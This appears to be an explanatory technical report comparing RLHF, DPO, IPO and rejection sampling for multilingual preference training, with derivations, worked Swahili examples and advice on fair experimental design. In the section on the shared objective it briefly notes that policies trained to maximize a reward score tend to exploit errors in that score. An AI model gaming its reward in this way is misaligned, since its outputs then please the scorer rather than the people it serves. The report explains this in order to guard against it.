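# Comparing RLHF, DPO, IPO and rejection sampling on multilingual preference tasks

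## What is being compared, and why many languages make it harder

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled, and adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. The labels come from people or from another model used in their place.

This report compares four ways of using preference labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a scoring model on the labels, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on labelled pairs of answers, without a scoring model. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, also learns directly from pairs but uses a different loss function. Rejection sampling draws several answers and keeps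 the one that a scoring model rates highest. Some writers use "RLHF" for the whole family of methods, but in comparisons with DPO it means online reinforcement learning against a scoring model, whether people or machines supplied the labels.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on these methods has dealt with English and Chinese. It is unclear how much of that research carries over to a model that must also serve speakers of Swahili, Turkish or Bengali.

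Suppose a farmer asks in English, "How do I stop stored maize from going mouldy?" One answer tells her to dry the grain fully, keep the sacks off the floor and check them every couple of weeks. The other tells her that mould is a common problem and that she should store maize with care. An annotator marks the first as better, and few people would disagree. Now suppose she asks the same question in Swahili, *Ninawezaje kuzuia mahindi yasiote ukungu ghalani?* One answer contains all the useful advice but switches to English halfway through, while the other is in natural Swahili but doesn't mention keeping the sacks off the floor. The annotator picks the natural one because a farmer who reads only Swahili gets more out of it, though a second annotator might well pick the other.

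Both difficulties occur in practice. In a joint multilingual test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the Kenyan team found many responses that mixed Swahili with English. For *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), two annotators compared answers from two models on 54 samples and agreed only 41% of the time. One called 51% of the comparisons a tie, while the other never used that label. They preferred some answers for better Swahili and others for clearer explanation or better reasoning. The annotators were co-authors and the sample was small, but these differences give some idea of how much a single label can hide.

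Each comparison with a winner is recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. This record is called a preference pair, and papers usually write it as (x, y_w, y_l), with w for the winner and l for the loser. Swahili pairs are often translated from English ones. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, into Swahili and four other languages. They kept the original labels, assuming that the better English answer is still the better one in translation.

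### From pretraining to preference training

A model goes through two stages of training before it learns from preferences. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to answer them by training it on example prompts with good answers. The model saved at the end of this stage is called the SFT checkpoint, and in a fair comparison every method starts from the same one.

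*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which later work still follows in outline. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set held about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 more, labellers ranked four to nine model outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield six pairs and nine yield 36. OpenAI trained a scoring model on these pairs. The last set had 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the scoring model rated the answer, and the rating was used to update the language model. Over 96% of the data was English.

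Repeating all this in another language takes a lot of work. Okapi, a 2023 dataset covering 26 languages, provides for each language 52,000 SFT examples, 42,000 preference comparisons and 64,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026). *IndoPref* (2025) notes that Okapi reached that scale with translated prompts.

Pipelines have also grown longer. The first version of Apertus, an open multilingual model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, had two post-training stages, SFT and then alignment (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports four stages for the next version: SFT, a second round of SFT on long documents, reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and then DPO. The smaller of the new version's two models goes through one more stage, based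 on a published charter of values. A comparison of preference methods has to change one stage and keep the others fixed, which is hard when each stage affects the model that the next one starts from.

The methods share a vocabulary, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, lay out in full. The model under training is the *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, and here it means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the policy π assigns the probability

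π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training shifts these probabilities. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint. RLHF, DPO and IPO all tie the policy to it in some way, and the experimenter chooses how strongly. Ouyang and colleagues included a penalty of this kind because, without one, a policy trained to maximize a score tends to exploit errors in that score.

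That score comes from the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to predict how well people would like the response. Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is informative, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions about which response people would prefer.

Two further distinctions concern who wrote the responses and when they are collected. Responses are *on-policy* if the model being trained wrote them and *off-policy* if they come from another model or from people. Training is *online* if it samples new responses as it proceeds and *offline* if it uses a fixed dataset. Offline training can start with on-policy data, although people often conflate the two distinctions. For example, if a team samples pairs from the SFT checkpoint, labels them once and trains the checkpoint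 on them for a week, the training is offline throughout, but the data are on-policy only at the start because training soon makes the model different from the one that wrote them.

The name of a method doesn't specify where its training answers come from. Dang and colleagues ran DPO on answers from two other models, Command and Command R+, so the data were off-policy and the training was offline. Their reinforcement learning runs used answers that the policy generated during training. A gap between the DPO and reinforcement learning results could therefore come from the algorithm, the source of the answers, or both. Xu and colleagues also used DPO, but with online pairs for their smaller model and a mixture of online and offline pairs for the larger one.

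### Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

"Better" can mean several things. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and most later work uses some version of that list.

*Helpfulness* means doing the task the user set, including the parts they left unsaid. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken water pump, a helpful model writes one that is ready to send rather than a page of tips on letter-writing.

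*Truthfulness* means making true statements about the world. Asked for the capital of Australia, a truthful model answers Canberra. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty because testing honesty would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, and they had no way to determine those beliefs.

*Harmlessness* is avoiding physical, psychological or social harm to people, and harm to the environment. For example, a harmless model declines to explain how to build a bomb. Harmlessness depends on place more visibly than the other qualities do. Askell and colleagues note that people and cultures differ on what is harmful and how harmful it is, so a label from one country may be wrong in another even when the translation is perfect.

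These are separate targets because a model can gain on one while it loses on another. A model that refuses every request does no direct harm and is useless. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give a milder case, a request for an email address. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the refusal higher, treating the request as a breach of privacy, while one trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the informative reply. Truth and usefulness can pull apart as well. People round numbers, tell white lies and endorse statements that are false but serve the listener's purpose. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) models the trade-off as a weighted sum,

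U = λ · U(helpfulness) + (1 − λ) · U(honesty),

where λ = 1 stands for a speaker who cares only about being useful and λ = 0 for one who cares only about the truth.

Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training labels, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a response preferred under one instruction could lose under the other. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argues, however, that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is not zero-sum. A reply can improve on both, for example by refusing to give a dangerous method and offering a safe one. Measuring whether a training method trades one quality for the other requires a separate score for each.

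### What "low-resource" means

Researchers often divide languages into high-resource and low-resource, usually without defining the boundary. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little agreement on its meaning. Some papers used it to mean a shortage of text or labelled data. Others used it to mean a lack of basic software, a shortage of linguists or native speakers, or political and financial constraints. Another theme was how much say a community has in what others build for it. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since researchers class Quechua as low-resource even though millions of people speak it.

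"Low-resourced" is also a relative term. Swahili is short of data compared with English, but rich in it compared with Numma-guhooni, another Kenyan language, because most of Kenya's digital and electronic media use English or Swahili and Numma-guhooni has practically no digital support. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that being low-resourced is a state a language may leave, not a property of the language itself.

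For preference training, it is useful to call a language low-resource to the extent that the model saw little text in it, little preference data exists in it, and the tools for evaluating answers in it are weak. The first condition depends on the model as much as on the language, and models can differ enormously. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark that put requests to 24 models in eight languages, excluded the Swahili output of two models as unusable. One refused 86% of the Swahili requests and 8% of the English ones, and the other refused 48% and 18%. Results on "low-resource languages" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced them.

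### Four ways in which languages complicate the comparison

Preference data are scarce outside a few languages, and much of what exists is translated. Dang and colleagues describe high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages". *CAPO* (2025) lists four earlier efforts to build multilingual preference data and reports that none of the datasets became public. Translated data can contain errors and unnatural phrasing. Native speakers who checked machine-translated Swahili prompts for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found English-sounding phrasing, a literal rendering of "mixed-race" where Swahili has the word *chotara*, and an invented word for a Sikh, *Msikh*, instead of *Mkalasinga*. A model trained on such text may learn these flaws along with the preferences.

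Reward models also perform unevenly across languages, even those with plenty of data. Dang and colleagues used one that agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 91.0% of rankings in Portuguese and 84.4% in Turkish, although agreement between two models does not show that either is right. This unevenness matters for a comparison because the methods rely on the reward model to different degrees. RLHF and rejection sampling use it to score every new response they sample, while DPO and IPO depend on it only if it labelled their preference data. A reward model that is weak in one language could therefore change the ranking of the methods in that language but not in others.

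The same doubt applies to the *judge*, the language model that many studies use to compare responses during evaluation. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* gave its judge all instructions in English, even for Swahili text. A native speaker checked 200 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 95% of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but those verdicts were about whether an English and a Swahili text meant the same thing. Deciding which of two Swahili answers is better is harder, and *Show Your Work in Swahili* found that two people may agree on it less than half the time. A worse problem arises if the judge and the reward model share a bias, such as one toward stiff, translated-sounding Swahili, because the method that exploits the reward model most thoroughly will then also look best in the evaluation.

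The starting model is better in some languages than in others. Rejection sampling can only choose among answers the model writes, so if all eight of its Swahili drafts are bad, the chosen one will be bad too. Online reinforcement learning has much the same problem early in training. An offline dataset can contain good answers from a stronger model, but the model being trained may be too weak in the language to learn much from them. Even a clear gain can be misleading, because a model that used to reply to Swahili prompts in English, a fault that Lee and colleagues set out to correct, may win many more comparisons once it replies in Swahili, even if its advice is no better.

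Anyone choosing among the four methods for a multilingual model therefore has three questions to answer. The first is how to run the comparison so that only the method differs between runs. The second is what to measure in each language, and who or what is qualified to measure it. The third is what differences between the methods are reasonable to expect, especially in the languages with the least data.

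## How each method learns from preferences

RLHF, DPO, IPO and rejection sampling can all start from the same preference pairs. RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective, and IPO replaces one part of it. Rejection sampling has no explicit objective of this kind, but a short calculation gives the distance it moves from the reference model, so it can be compared with the other methods by that distance.

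### The shared objective

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a response y that the policy writes to a training prompt x, and E stands for the average over prompts and responses. π_ref is the reference model, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it. KL is the KL divergence, which is itself an average over the policy's responses:

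KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy stops giving responses that made up seven eighths of its output and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Each remaining response is now eight times as likely, so the KL divergence from the old policy is log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, adds that the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied, because maximizing reward alone would collapse them onto a few high-scoring ones.

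For any reward function, the best policy has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula for π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024), which introduced IPO, includes a short proof in an appendix. Dividing J(π) by β and rearranging gives −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

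Suppose two answers to the question about stored maize are equally likely under the reference model, and the more useful one scores one point higher. The best policy gives the more useful answer about 73% of their combined probability when β = 1, about 88% when β = 0.5, and about 99.995% when β = 0.1.

Beta is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling beta. If a reward model separates good and bad Swahili answers by half as many points as English ones, the same beta constrains the policy twice as strongly in Swahili. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result.

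### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT checkpoint with an extra layer that outputs one number. To learn from pairs it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

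Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training then minimizes

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

over the recorded pairs. A pair that the model already scores two points apart in the right order adds about 0.13 to this loss. The same gap in the wrong order adds about 2.13, so the wrongly ordered pairs do most of the work.

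The rule places all responses to a prompt on one scale from worst to best, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish two groups of annotators with opposite preferences from one undecided group. If half the annotators prefer the natural Swahili answer and half prefer the complete one, the two answers get equal scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a result that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal such groups, but rankings of three or more responses can.

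With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning begins. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the trainer stores the probability of every token at the time of writing.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The trainer subtracts β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], which builds the KL penalty into the reward.
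3. A second network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what the value model predicted is the token's *advantage*, written A.
4. The trainer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It does so in small steps by maximizing min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its stored one.
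5. After a few such steps, the trainer discards the responses and the updated policy writes new ones.

The clipping in step 4 limits how much the policy changes in a single round. With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. Beta limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over the whole run.

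REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without the value model. Winata and colleagues class it as a variant of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. The policy writes k responses to the same prompt, and each one is compared with the average of the rest:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards)/(k − 1)

where R_i is the score of response i after the KL penalty. Suppose four responses earn 2, 1, 0 and 1. The other three average 0.67 for the best response, so its advantage is +1.33. The worst has −1.33, and the two in the middle have zero. The trainer then raises or lowers the log-probability of each whole response in proportion to its advantage.

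Both algorithms subtract a baseline, which is the value model's prediction in PPO and the average reward of the other responses in RLOO. Rafailov and colleagues note that such a term leaves the best policy unchanged, but without it the updates can be too noisy to learn from. In RLOO, the subtraction also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all the answers to a prompt, so scoring every Swahili answer two points too low does no damage. The subtraction doesn't reduce the harm from a reward model that ranks Swahili answers in the wrong order.

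### Rejection sampling

When developers apply rejection sampling at answer time, they call it best-of-n, after the n responses that the model writes. The model's weights stay as they were. The user still receives responses from a new distribution, and its distance from the original has a simple upper limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the model's own responses to a prompt that score below a given one. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1) at u, because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average log of that density, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The formula is exact when no two responses share a score, and ties or repeated responses only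 make the divergence smaller.

The limit on KL divergence is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and about 3.2 at n = 64, so drawing four times as many samples raises it by about 1.3 nats. Here n controls how far the model can move, as beta does in the other methods. The limit doesn't depend on how good the reward model is, so a small KL divergence only means that the model hasn't moved far, and it may have moved in the wrong direction.

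Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before. If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good answer 56% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 96% of the time. If only 0.5% are good, these figures drop to 8% and 27%.

Generating 64 answers to every question takes a lot of compute once a model is in use, and Rafailov and colleagues call best-of-n impractical for that reason even at moderate n. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra sampling during training instead. A team draws n responses to each training prompt, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss, −log π(y_best | x). It can then repeat the process with the improved model. RAFT and ReST, both published in 2023, are methods of this kind, which Winata and colleagues label "SFT-like".

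The loss contains no term for the n − 1 losing responses. Their probabilities fall only because all probabilities must sum to one, and a bad response that shares most of its wording with the winner may even become more likely. RLHF, DPO and IPO all lower the probability of losing responses directly. The KL limit applies to the best-of-n distribution, which fine-tuning only approximates, so extra passes over the kept responses or extra rounds can move the policy further from its starting point.

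### DPO: removing the reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. If rewards determine the best policy, a policy also determines the rewards for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), the term β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is beta times the *log-ratio margin*

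h = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

which measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Putting β·h into the reward-model loss in place of the score difference yields the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · h)]

Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so h = 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−β·h). The weight is one half at the start, approaches one for pairs the policy has in the wrong order, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

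Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same best policy as RLHF, even though it skips the reward model. This holds even for preferences that the Bradley-Terry model describes badly, as long as some reward function with finite scores fits the preferences best. However, training on a finite dataset may not reach that policy. RLHF measures the KL penalty on responses the policy has just written. In DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model's probabilities for the responses in the dataset.

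The source of the responses matters for the same reason. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues on *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses a policy might write. Offline methods such as DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy under consideration. Online reinforcement learning needs the data to cover only the best policy's responses, because it can sample new responses and score them.

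The loss also differs from what a developer probably wants, because it depends on h, and h can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −50, and training moves the chosen one to −55 and the rejected one to −70. The margin rises from 0 to 15, but the chosen response is now about 148 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. According to the current documentation of TRL, a widely used open-source training library, DPO typically widens the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response rather than by raising that of the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO has the same weakness, because its loss also depends only on the margin.

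### IPO: a target instead of a push

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat RLHF and DPO as one case of a broader objective:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates y, and y′ comes from the same source as the responses in the dataset. The term p(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases, and it sets how much each level of preference counts. Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), gives the same objective as RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

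Log-odds increase steeply as a probability approaches 100%. Going from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning adds 0.41, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite gap between the two rewards, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. Increasing beta doesn't change this, because infinity divided by a larger beta is still infinity. The penalty that should keep the policy near the reference model therefore stops working for the pairs whose labels look unanimous.

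RLHF has some accidental protection against overfitting. Developers regularize the reward model and stop its training early, which keeps its scores finite, and the resulting underfitting makes the policy more cautious. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximizes its plain chance of winning against the responses in the dataset, minus the KL penalty. That chance can't exceed one, so the penalty always counts. The objective also doesn't require one consistent ranking, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists its tolerance of cyclic preferences as an advantage. The loss is a squared error:

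L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

h is the same log-ratio margin as in DPO. (The original paper writes τ for β.) The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both directions. A pair has a target of 1/β when read as "the chosen response beat the rejected one" and a target of zero when read as "the rejected response did not win". The margin that best fits both targets is their average, 1/(2β). DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's loss rises once the margin passes 1/(2β).

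With two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, the IPO solution gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO approaches 100% at either setting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested both losses on three made-up responses, a, b and c, with each pair compared once and a consistent ranking. DPO converged on always giving a, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large. The policy had only three adjustable parameters and was not a language model, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics but can't show how much the problem matters in a real training run.

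A fixed target can still leave the policy ranking a pair wrongly, because IPO adds the target to the reference model's existing preference. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a policy that reaches it exactly still favours the rejected response by 3. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimal policy also depends on how the dataset's responses were sampled, so a response gains more from training if the dataset compares it with weak responses.

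### One noisy pair under both losses

Take the pair of Swahili answers about maize, one in natural Swahili and the other more complete but partly in English. Suppose many annotators label it and a fraction p of them choose the natural answer. DPO's average loss on these labels is

−p · log σ(β·h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−β·h)

It is lowest where σ(β·h) = p, which means h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. IPO's average loss is

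p · (h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2β))²

and its lowest point is h = (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 0.1 the best margins are as follows. The columns headed "odds" give the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the natural answer against the other one.

| Share choosing the natural answer | DPO margin | DPO odds | IPO margin | IPO odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | × 1 | 0 | × 1 |
| 65% | 6.2 | × 490 | 1.5 | × 4.5 |
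| 80% | 13.9 | × 1,050,000 | 3 | × 20 |
| 100% | unbounded | unbounded | 5 | × 148 |

DPO's margins are larger than IPO's in the middle rows, but much of that gap is a difference in scale. Raising DPO's beta to 0.46 brings its margins to 3.0 at 80% and 1.3 at 65%, close to IPO's. Rescaling can't close the gap in the last row, because no value of beta makes DPO's margin finite there.

That row describes most preference data. If one annotator labels a pair once, 100% of its labels favour the chosen response, whatever other annotators would have said. Among 1,000 different pairs, each with a true preference of 65% and a single label, about 350 labels will go against the majority view, but every one of them will appear unanimous in the dataset. DPO's loss on each of those pairs keeps falling as the margin grows in the wrong direction. IPO's loss also pulls the policy the wrong way, but only towards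 a margin of 5, which limits the damage from each bad label.

In practice DPO's margins stay finite. The weight σ(−β·h) drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a margin of 50, so the margin grows very slowly by the time training ends. Its final value therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on beta. What a network learns from one pair also affects others. If it treats similar pairs alike, conflicting labels on them should act somewhat like repeated labels on a single pair and bring the effective share below 100%. How much this helps depends on how many similar pairs there are.

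### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

All the formulas so far use log π(y | x), the log-probability of a whole response, which is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Some training code instead divides this sum by the number of tokens, which changes the meaning of beta.

When IPO compares two 100-token responses at β = 0.1, summing log-probabilities over tokens gives a target of 5 nats for the entire response, or 0.05 nats per token. Averaging them makes the target 5 nats per token, or 500 over the response. A developer would have to set β to 10 to recover the summed version. Raising the probability of the chosen response may not be enough to reach the averaged target. If its tokens start with an average log-probability of −1, they can rise by at most 1 nat on average, because no probability exceeds one. At least 4 nats per token must then come from lowering the probability of the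 rejected response.

When responses differ in length, no single change to beta makes the two versions equivalent. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so the choice of version can also affect languages differently.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page for TRL 0.9.4, released in 2024, states that the IPO loss averages over the tokens of a response while the DPO loss sums over them. The page attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the loss printed in that paper uses the probability of the whole response. By August 2026, Hugging Face had rewritten the page. It now equates beta with the paper's τ, no longer states whether IPO sums or averages, and lists a length-normalized version of DPO under the name "sigmoid_norm". Anyone comparing DPO with IPO in TRL should therefore read the loss function in the installed version and report whether it sums or averages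 over tokens.

Sources define IPO's target differently. The 2024 page from Hugging Face describes beta as the reciprocal of the gap, which would make the target 1/β, and the formula in Raheja and Pochhi has the same effect. The original target is half as large, 1/(2β), so a run at β = 0.1 under the 1/β convention matches one at β = 0.05 under the original. Two papers can therefore report the same beta for IPO but use different targets.

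### What each method needs

The methods also differ in which models they need during training. RLHF with PPO needs the most, since it trains a policy and a value model and also uses a reward model and a reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the reward model's scores are used to train both the policy and the value model, so an error in those scores affects both. DPO and IPO need only the policy and the reference model. Their dataset is fixed, so the trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory. Hugging Face provides a setting for this. RLHF can't compute these log-probabilities in advance because the policy generates the responses during training.

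| Method | Preference pairs | Reward model | Fresh samples | Models in memory | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | To train the reward model | Yes | Throughout training | Policy, value, reward, reference | Beta, clipping range ε, learning rates for two networks, update steps per batch |
| RLHF with RLOO | To train the reward model | Yes | Throughout training, k per prompt | Policy, reward, reference | Beta, k, learning rate |
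| Best-of-n | To train the reward model | Yes | n for every user request | Policy, reward | n, sampling temperature |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | To train the reward model | Yes | n per training prompt in each round | Policy and reward while sampling, policy alone while training | n, sampling temperature, number of rounds, learning rate, passes over the data |
| DPO | To train the policy | No | None | Policy and reference, or policy alone with stored log-probabilities | Beta, learning rate, passes over the data |
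| IPO | To train the policy | No | None | Same as DPO | Beta, learning rate, passes over the data, summed or averaged log-probabilities |

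## Making the training runs comparable

A comparison of preference methods consists of several *arms*. Each arm starts with a copy of the same model and either trains it with its own method or leaves it untrained. Any other difference between two arms is a confound, because it can produce a gap in results that looks like an effect of the method. Eight things need checking: the starting checkpoint, the source of the labels, the source of the responses, the prompts, the compute, the tuning, the choice of checkpoint to evaluate and the random seeds.

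### The starting checkpoint and the labels

Every trained arm should start from the same SFT checkpoint and use it as the reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show how much the starting point can matter. ORPO, which normally combines SFT and preference training in a single stage, scored 14.8% in their tests on AlpacaEval 2, an English benchmark on which a language model judges each answer against a reference answer. When they ran SFT first and then applied only ORPO's preference loss, it scored 24.1%, and DPO from the same checkpoint scored 23.4%. DPO's lead of almost nine points over the original ORPO disappeared once both methods had a separate SFT stage.

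The amount of SFT data can also change how the methods rank. The same team trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, then applied eight preference methods to each checkpoint. With about 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With 1–5%, DPO and IPO did better than most of the others. A multilingual checkpoint may have seen a hundred times more SFT examples in English than in Swahili, so the ranking might differ between the two languages for this reason alone, but an English experiment isn't enough to infer that safely.

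All four methods should also get their preferences from one source. If people labelled the DPO pairs while a reward model scored the RL samples, one method could score higher only because its labels were better. *RRHF* (2023), an early comparison of a ranking method with PPO, dealt with this by using one public reward model for both. Here, one reward model should label the DPO and IPO pairs, select the samples kept in rejection sampling and score the RL samples.

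Every arm has to use the same scoring rule, including any adjustments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open model, lowers the score of an over-long answer during RL, but only if the score is positive. If an RL arm uses such a penalty while the DPO labels come from the raw score, the RL model will probably write shorter answers, and a judge may score them higher or lower for their length. *Rufus-Air* also points out that scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no shared zero across datasets. They have none across languages either, so a rule such as "keep every answer that scores above zero" could discard most of the Swahili answers and few of the English ones. Picking the best answer within each prompt avoids this problem.

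With a shared reward model, DPO and IPO lose the advantage of learning directly from human labels. A team that already has human labels may prefer to test which method uses them best. In that case, DPO and IPO should train on the human-labelled pairs, and the reward model should train on exactly the same pairs. This comparison is also fair, but its results reflect the reward model's errors as well as the algorithm. Both designs need a scorer other than that reward model for the final evaluation.

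### Responses, prompts and languages

Pairs written by a stronger model can give DPO and IPO an advantage, because RL and rejection sampling use only the trained model's own answers. Such pairs can also put DPO and IPO at a disadvantage, because they may not contain the mistakes that the trained model makes most often. The simplest remedy is to run DPO and IPO twice, once on off-policy pairs and once on the trained model's own samples.

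Rejection sampling already needs a pool of sampled answers, and the same pool can supply the preference pairs for DPO and IPO. Suppose the SFT checkpoint writes eight answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes a training example for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for DPO and IPO. The three methods then use the same prompts and chosen answers, and differ only in the loss and in whether they use the rejected answer.

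All arms should train on the same prompts, in the same proportions by language. *Rufus-Air* reports RL runs on two sets of prompts, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF. HelpSteer3 offered more varied tasks, but the reward rose slowly, and the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The paper attributes this to the reward model, which had trouble scoring answers to those prompts reliably. The released model was trained with HH-RLHF.

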